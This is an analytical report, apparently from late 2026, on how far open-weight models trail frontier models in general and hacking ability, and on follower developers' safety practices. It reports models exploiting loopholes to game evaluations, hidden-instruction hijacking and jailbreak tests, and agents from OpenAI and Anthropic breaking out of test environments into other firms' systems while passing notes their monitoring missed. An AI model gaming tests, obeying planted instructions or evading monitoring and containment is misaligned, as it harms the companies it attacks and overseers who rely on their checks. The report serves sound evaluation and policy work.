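Distillation and open base models are obvious candidates for the missing difference, but release dates could explain some of it too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If a follower released its own model as soon as it was ready, a 114-day delay by the leader would make the follower seem almost four months closer than it was. Adding 114 days to a measured lag of four months gives nearly eight months. Over that time, falling costs can make up for a budget gap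 of 6 to 1 if they fall 16-fold a year, or 14 to 1 if they fall 60-fold.

A four-month lag suggests that followers had advantages beyond cheaper chips and the slow progress in pre-training that the older estimate describes. It doesn't prove that they took their abilities from the leaders' models, because leaders also spend money on things the tests barely measure, such as a model's ability to handle images or how pleasant it is to work with.

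### How researchers put different tests on one scale

Most tests are useful only for a while. Early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones close to 100 per cent, so no single test can follow progress for long. Ho and colleagues solved this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, and α describes how sharply scores on a test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α were 4, for example, a model 0.2 units above the difficulty would score 69 per cent. Software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and α values that best reproduce all 1,324 known scores, which come from 179 models on 38 tests. This makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other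 models' scores link their tests.

On this scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of the method for its index.

A single capability score hides a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that used images, while Google's models showed the opposite pattern. A follower can also be close behind on average but far behind on one ability, so the average may mislead anyone who mainly wants to know about hacking.

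### The lag in hacking ability

AISI, the British institute, measured hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems that call for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a Claude model five months older.

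AISI also ran longer tests, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's model did worse than another Claude model that was already seven months old and had not been a leader in hacking.

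AISI therefore estimates that the best open-weight model is four to seven months behind the leaders overall, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

CAISI, the US government centre, reached similar conclusions when it assessed GLM-5.2. It judged the model to be as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. These steps matter because a badly configured server can make an open model perform worse, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

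AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together in July and reported scores rather than a lag. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 and far below the leading American models. One part of the test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns points for each stage it completes, from triggering the flaw to running its own code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact percentages.

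| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, and its designers included a path for an attacker to find.

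The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 kept track of long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2, which had often finished the early stages but solved no challenges in one of Irregular's test sets. On FrontierCyber, a harder set, K3 made progress but had no confirmed solutions.

Newer measurements put the lag toward the upper end of AISI's range. Summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026, although Axios reported that Z.ai's own scores had placed it close to the leaders. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test using photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

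| Who measured | Published (2026) | Follower | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | Best open models since January | Many abilities combined | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Many abilities combined | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
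| Epoch AI | September | Best open models | Reasoning about photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can raise its model's score on a public test just by building practice environments that closely resemble the test. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 give some support to this explanation, since one of the tests is not public. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combination of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software that comes with it.

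| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

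GLM-5.2 was only six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test but 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. However, GLM-5.2 also did badly on the two public hacking tests, so whether a test is public can't fully explain why the gap varies. Difficulty also matters, because all three models score close to the maximum in school mathematics and it's hard to tell from those scores how far apart they are.

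Short tasks also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are on long tasks. Suppose one model succeeds at each step of an attack 98.5 per cent of the time and another 93 per cent. They look almost equal on single steps, but on a chain of 32 steps with no second chances, the better model finishes 62 per cent of the time and the weaker one 10 per cent. That gap is close to the actual one between the leading models and Kimi K3 in "The Last Ones". This is only an illustration, because real attacks allow some mistakes and the steps aren't independent, but it shows how a follower can be four months behind on short tasks and seven on long ones.

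A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, which depends on how fast the leaders were improving. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete half the time, with length measured by how long human experts need. For models released since 2024, that length doubled every 5.7 months. GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, so it could handle tasks about half as long as the leaders could. If the leaders' task length had doubled every three months, they could have handled tasks almost four times as long as GLM-5 could, with the same lag.

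Epoch AI's figures for general ability show how much the answer depends on the measure. In May 2026 the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points on its index. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points are worth almost seven months at the usual pace. OpenAI needed more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a step of about that size. The lag in months is measured from the first closed model at the follower's level, while the gap in points is measured to the best closed model of the day. Because the leaders progress in jumps, the two measures can disagree.

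In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model will take to get from 51 to 60.

Some features of the tests put the followers at a disadvantage. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and it thinks this slightly understated their abilities. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, although open models are much cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user who can afford many attempts may not mind an unreliable model. If K3 completes the simulated attack one time in ten, and each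 attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. More attempts don't help with tasks a model can't do, though, and K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability was three months and about 7 points in October 2025 and slightly more in May 2026, but the one-month difference is small enough to be noise.

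Cloutier and colleagues offer an explanation that could fit both results. They argue that the gap opens when a leader finds a new way to make models more useful and closes as others copy it, so they look at three periods separately. In the first, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, until July 2024. After OpenAI introduced reasoning with o1-preview, DeepSeek caught up in 8.5 months with an updated version of R1. In the current period, when models work as agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period.

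Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last one depends on which model counts as the leader. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of unusual machine-learning problems, supports the early part of the trend. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but only four months separated o1-preview from R1.

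In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The latest estimates of the lag compare open models with models from before those jumps. GLM-5.2 caught up with these earlier models, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the later ones as quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, released in August, is six to seven months, which also places the comparison before April. Until an open model matches Mythos Preview on the same tests, researchers can measure only how long the lag behind it has lasted so far.

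### Which followers these figures leave out

Nearly all of these studies compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. But some followers keep their models closed. Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026, scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's data, almost the same as models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months before. The preview version of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max came out on the same day as Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower, 150.2 against 151.6. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a poor guide to how far behind any particular company is.

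The figures also describe only the best followers. A developer with less money or skill than Z.ai or Moonshot may be years behind if it trains from scratch instead of downloading one of their models. People with ordinary equipment wait longer, since they need models small enough to run at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of a frontier model within a year of its release.

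Published estimates of the lag leave out followers that release nothing, including any government or military programme that trains models in secret. They also leave out the leaders' unreleased models. If a leader is already using a better model internally, an open model four months behind the leader's public model is more than four months behind the leader's best one. The published lag is still the more useful figure for someone worried about what an attacker can download, but it does not measure how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

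## Do the developers who catch up take less care?

A follower that reaches a dangerous ability six months after the leader adds less risk if it tests and protects its model as well as the leader did. Followers do worse on most published measures, although the measures have large gaps and the leaders also had serious accidents in 2026.

### What counts as evidence of care

Outsiders judge how careful a developer is by its published safety plans, its tests for dangerous abilities, what its models refuse to do, its use of outside testers, its security, and its willingness to delay a release, but each of these can mislead.

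The plans are usually safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks are easy to compare, but a company can ignore its framework or rewrite it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that publishes no framework may still follow internal rules or its government's rules.

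Test results are better evidence, if the developer publishes them. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported scores for programming but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to attack, as CAISI noted. Two months later it published hacking scores for GLM-5.3. Such scores show that a developer tested for a danger, but not what it would have done about a worrying result. A developer that publishes no scores may still have tested privately.

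Refusals are the easiest sign of care for outsiders to count, but a model that refused everybody would get a perfect score, and refusals can block the wrong people. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading US models and ran into their guardrails. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The US models would have scored better than GLM-5.2 on a count of refusals, even though they were refusing the victim of the attack.

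Outside testers have less reason than the developer to make a model look good, but somebody has to choose the tests, pay for them and publish the results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do with them. So we can infer little about a developer from the lack of a published outside test. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but the developer of a closed model has to grant access, especially if the testers want its filters switched off.

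Security is the hardest part to judge, because companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights. A delayed release is more convincing evidence of care than a promise, because the company gives something up by waiting, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. But the length of a delay doesn't show how well the company used the time, and a company can say it is delaying out of caution when it needed the time anyway.

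### Outside tests of the downloadable models

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, which was only a few months ahead of GLM-5.2 on such tasks, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish one of the tests.

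CAISI got a more mixed result from the same model. It wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, and picked the one that worked best. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

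But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, each with up to 300 turns. Although ten tasks is a small sample, a model that refused a quarter of such requests would have only about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none of ten independent tasks. GLM-5.2 therefore probably refuses such requests rarely or never.

The wording of the requests probably explains most of the difference. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that state a harmful purpose. An ExploitBench task describes a technical problem without stating a criminal purpose, and a defender might have a good reason to make the same request. A sensible attacker would leave out the purpose too. This may also be why SaferAI saw no refusals, if its tasks read more like technical problems than threats.

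GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how useful they would be.

GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. In a hijacking attack, somebody hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping that an agent will read and follow them. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind, and none worked. It then used software that searches for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

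CAISI ran the US models as the public gets them, with their filters switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without whatever filters Z.ai uses in its own service. This is the right comparison for judging what an attacker can get from each model, but it is less useful for judging whether Z.ai trains its models with less care than Anthropic or OpenAI, because part of the difference comes from filters that a downloaded model can't have. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

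AISI and CAISI reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or to break into a simulated company network. CAISI calls the assessment preliminary, and the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. They also switched off the US models' filters to compare abilities, so the assessment doesn't show how often those models would have refused. The institutes first published it on 23 July, when Moonshot planned to release K3's weights within four days. TechInformed reports that Moonshot went ahead with the release. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that increasingly capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

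| Tester | Model | What the tester asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks | No refusals |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks in building attacks | No refusals |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models, less than other Chinese ones |
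| AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Building attacks and attacking a simulated network | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 attack scenarios | No refusals |

Three testers working separately found the same weakness in three models from two companies, so one badly designed test is unlikely to explain the finding. But the evidence covers only a few of the best-known developers who catch up, and most of it concerns hacking.

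### Ratings of whole companies

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts on AI safety and governance then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

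The table shows the overall result and three of the six areas. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, run by the company or by outsiders. "Current harms" covers the models' results on standard safety tests, along with privacy, past incidents and military use.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− |
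| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The gap between leaders and followers is widest in risk assessment, where the three leaders all got a C+ and both Z.ai and Alibaba failed. On current harms, the two Chinese companies were only one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and well ahead of Meta. Their models apparently perform almost as well as the leaders' on ordinary safety tests, but the companies do much less, at least in public, to find out whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

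The reviewers' comments explain some of the low grades. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and reviewers objected that they left the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. At xAI, reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking worrying test results to release decisions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it for a more detailed framework and for paying outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. The leading companies also had faults. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

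### Objections to the ratings

The index relies on what companies disclose, and the institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey and took the last four places. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but not answering also lowers a company's grade directly, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and the answers could have provided evidence for others.

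This could be unfair to Chinese companies, which work under binding national laws and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary safety documents. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven experts works in Beijing. It's hard to know how well the correction worked, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Each expert could also decide how to weigh the indicators within an area.

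Some indicators also measure agreement with a policy. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company could oppose such a ban. With 37 indicators, this can't have affected the totals much, but it means the index is not entirely neutral.

Small differences in score don't mean much either. xAI failed with 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D− and only 0.22 below Alibaba, which passed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The index also left out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when AISI and CAISI tested it in July. Its evidence stops on 3 June, before K3, GLM-5.3 and the summer's accidents.

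Despite these objections, the broad order is probably right. The gap between the lowest of the three leaders (2.01) and the highest of the others (1.32) is large, and the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which don't depend on anyone's paperwork, point the same way.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is narrower and measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly included companies. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the middle. xAI did badly in both indexes. DeepSeek and Meta scored low even though both had released open weights, so a developer can release a model and still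 disclose little about how it was made. IBM's high score doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's, because the index scores only disclosure.

### How the models behave as agents

A company's models can behave better or worse than its grades suggest. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, has compared models' behaviour directly. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, covers 17 tests. In one, Gray Swan put models into 25 scenarios where they could get a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places.

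Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that exploited loopholes most often. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that two closed models did so even more often, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent of the time) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent).

Gray Swan also tested whether hidden instructions could take control of a model within 15 attacks. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. The attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

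Google DeepMind therefore had the best model on one test and one of the worst on another. Gemini 4 Argon is its flagship and Flash belongs to a separate line, so the company may have put more work into Argon. A single grade for the company would hide this difference. Nvidia's result is an even clearer reason not to judge developers by nationality or wealth instead of testing their models. It is a rich American company, and its model was the easiest of all to manipulate.

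These tests measure results, which depend on skill as well as care. A developer might work hard to prevent hijacking and still fail because its model isn't good enough to recognise a disguised instruction. The reason for the failure doesn't matter to somebody deciding whether to use the model, but it does matter for predicting how followers will behave, because they may overcome a lack of skill as their models improve and still have little interest in safety.

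### Signs of change at Chinese developers

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It had removed hacking-related data from the training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, but had kept general programming material. According to The Indian Express, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the figures.

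If they are right, the measures doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The filtered model still succeeded about four times out of five and beat its predecessor. General programming skill probably accounts for much of this, since an agent that can understand and repair complicated software already has many of the skills needed to attack it.

Removing data on a technique protects better than refusal training against somebody who gets past the refusals, because the model never learned the technique, whereas refusal training only hides the ability. A determined user could train the ability back in, but would need suitable data, compute and skill. Removing data is therefore well suited to open-weight models such as K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 4 November.

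Moonshot also said that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier means the best models of any kind, the promise is weak, because a company several months behind the leaders rarely extends that frontier. Moonshot could still release a model as dangerous as any that US companies had already built and kept closed. If the frontier means the best open-weight models, the promise is much stronger, and K3.1 Pro may already test it, because K3 led the open-weight models on hacking in July and K3.1 Pro is better than K3 by Moonshot's own measure.

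Moonshot's motives are uncertain too. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting the export of tools that help find software flaws. Moonshot may have wanted to stay ahead of the rules. A safeguard that a company adopts under pressure can work as well as any other, but the company may drop it once the pressure ends.

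Other Chinese companies have moved in the same direction. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column from December, lists several examples:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for extreme risks. It was the first major Chinese AI company to do this.
- DeepSeek hired an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
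- Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

Thorbecke contrasts these steps with an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, apparently by Chinese developers. Only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. This figure probably overstates the problem, because so many releases must include many small models that needed no special report. But it suggests that Tencent's report was unusual.

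The Chinese government has also paid more attention to the subject. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, explicitly adds loss of control of AI systems to the risks it covers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a new safety department. Concordia AI also runs its own tests of leading models from several countries, and in May it said that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

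Most of this evidence consists of announcements, and a developer can publish a long report and still have weak safeguards. Even so, the Chinese companies' grades in the July index already seem out of date. In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, without publishing any hacking scores. By August it was publishing scores, giving selected security partners early access and delaying the release of the weights. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic still found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass, so Z.ai's procedures have improved faster than the safeguards themselves.

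### The leaders' own accidents

Anthropic and OpenAI, which had two of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry, took the top two places in the July index. That same month, both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and broken into one other company's systems, and Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies. According to Gioino's (2026) Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI reported in September that agents had escaped again, and it paused training.

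In July's incidents, the agents were running without some of the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and Anthropic said that its models lacked the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. Developers have a legitimate reason to test this way, because they can't measure how dangerous a model could be if it keeps refusing. AISI and CAISI also switch off filters for this reason when they measure abilities. But with the filters off, a developer has to rely on the test environment to contain the agents and on its own monitoring to notice when they get out. At OpenAI, the agents got out and the monitoring did not flag what they were doing. They had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack.

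Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, argues that the tests laboratories publish before releasing a model may not represent the conditions in which they use it themselves. A company can test a model thoroughly for its customers while already running it internally with fewer protections. The institute's index makes a related criticism of OpenAI, recommending that it evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

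The accidents don't show that the leaders are less careful than the followers. The leaders' models are better at hacking, so they need stronger containment. The public also knows about the break-ins largely because the companies investigated and published what they found. A follower with weaker monitoring might never learn that its agents had left a test environment, or might learn of it and keep quiet. A clean record at Z.ai or xAI is therefore weak evidence of good containment.

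The accidents show that frameworks, outside tests and refusals measure only some of the care that matters. Nobody could have predicted from the grades that the top two companies would have these break-ins within a few weeks of each other. The ratings are a better guide to which companies try to understand their models' dangers than to which can contain them.

### Do lateness, openness or nationality predict weak practice?

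Of the three predictors of carelessness, lateness is the best. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, and all three score higher than any of the other six companies, which average 0.75. The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fit this pattern. But followers differ a lot, from Mistral's 0.33 to Meta's 1.32, so you can't tell how careless a company is just from knowing it is a follower. The leaders also have far more money to spend on testing and writing reports, both of which raise a company's score. Some of the gap may reflect what followers can afford, and that part would shrink as they grow.

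Open-weight models have less protection in an attacker's hands, because the developer's filters and monitoring don't come with the weights. But openness is a poor guide to how much care the developer took. xAI's closed Grok 4.7 exploited loopholes more often than the open-weight models in Gray Swan's test, and xAI's grade was lower than Z.ai's. GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking better and answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese open-weight models, although all of them were equally open.

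The gap between US-owned and Chinese companies nearly disappears without the three leaders, all of which are US-owned. The five US-owned companies in the index average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the two US-owned companies outside the lead, Meta and xAI, average only 0.99. The ninth company, which is French, scored lowest of all. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and a different panel of experts or a few more survey answers might have shifted the averages by well over the remaining gap of 0.25.

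## Why might more competitors mean less safety?

More developers can mean more danger even if none of them changes its behaviour, because each additional one might deploy something harmful. Independently of this, competition can add to the danger if developers cut their precautions to win.

### One mistake among many developers

Suppose that each of n developers has the same probability p of deploying a dangerous model in a given year, and that one developer's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The probability that at least one of them makes that mistake is

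1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Developers | If each has a 1% risk | If each has a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |

For ten developers to keep their combined risk at 5 per cent, each would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5 per cent.

Developers aren't equally careful, and the careless ones account for most of the total risk. Three developers with a risk of 1 per cent each have a combined risk of 3 per cent. Adding two developers with a risk of 10 per cent each raises the combined risk to 21 per cent.

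In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act for everyone, as a developer does when it releases weights that nobody can recall. Even if all the members mean well, some will misjudge the consequences, and the most optimistic one decides for the rest. Suppose that releasing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that developers' estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly think the release beneficial 16 per cent of the time. With five developers, at least one would make this mistake 58 per cent of the time.

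Both calculations treat the developers' errors as independent, but they are linked. Developers copy each other's recipes, train on each other's outputs and use the same public tests, so they probably miss many of the same dangers. If ten developers with a 5 per cent risk always erred together, the chance of at least one dangerous deployment would stay at 5 per cent. If they were equally likely each year to err together or independently, the chance would be about 23 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if they always erred independently.

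Linked errors don't reduce the average number of dangerous deployments, though. If ten developers each have a 5 per cent risk of a dangerous deployment a year, there will be one every two years on average. If their errors are perfectly linked, there will instead be ten at once every twenty years on average, which could be worse because no unaffected developer is left to help.

The formula is therefore most useful for harm that a single release can cause. If attackers can get everything they need from one open-weight model, a second adds little. For smaller harms that add up, such as fraud, the average number of bad releases matters more, and that number grows in proportion to the number of developers.

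### A model of a race

The best-known formal model of developers cutting their precautions to win comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
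- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

In the last rule, e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

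Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. They think this is close to real AI research, where teams know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

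1. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s × (1 − e), so winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The team gains ε × s × e ÷ μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, so it loses ε ÷ n.
4. The team has no reason to change s when the gain equals the loss, or s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n.

Solving for s gives

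s = μ ÷ (n × e)

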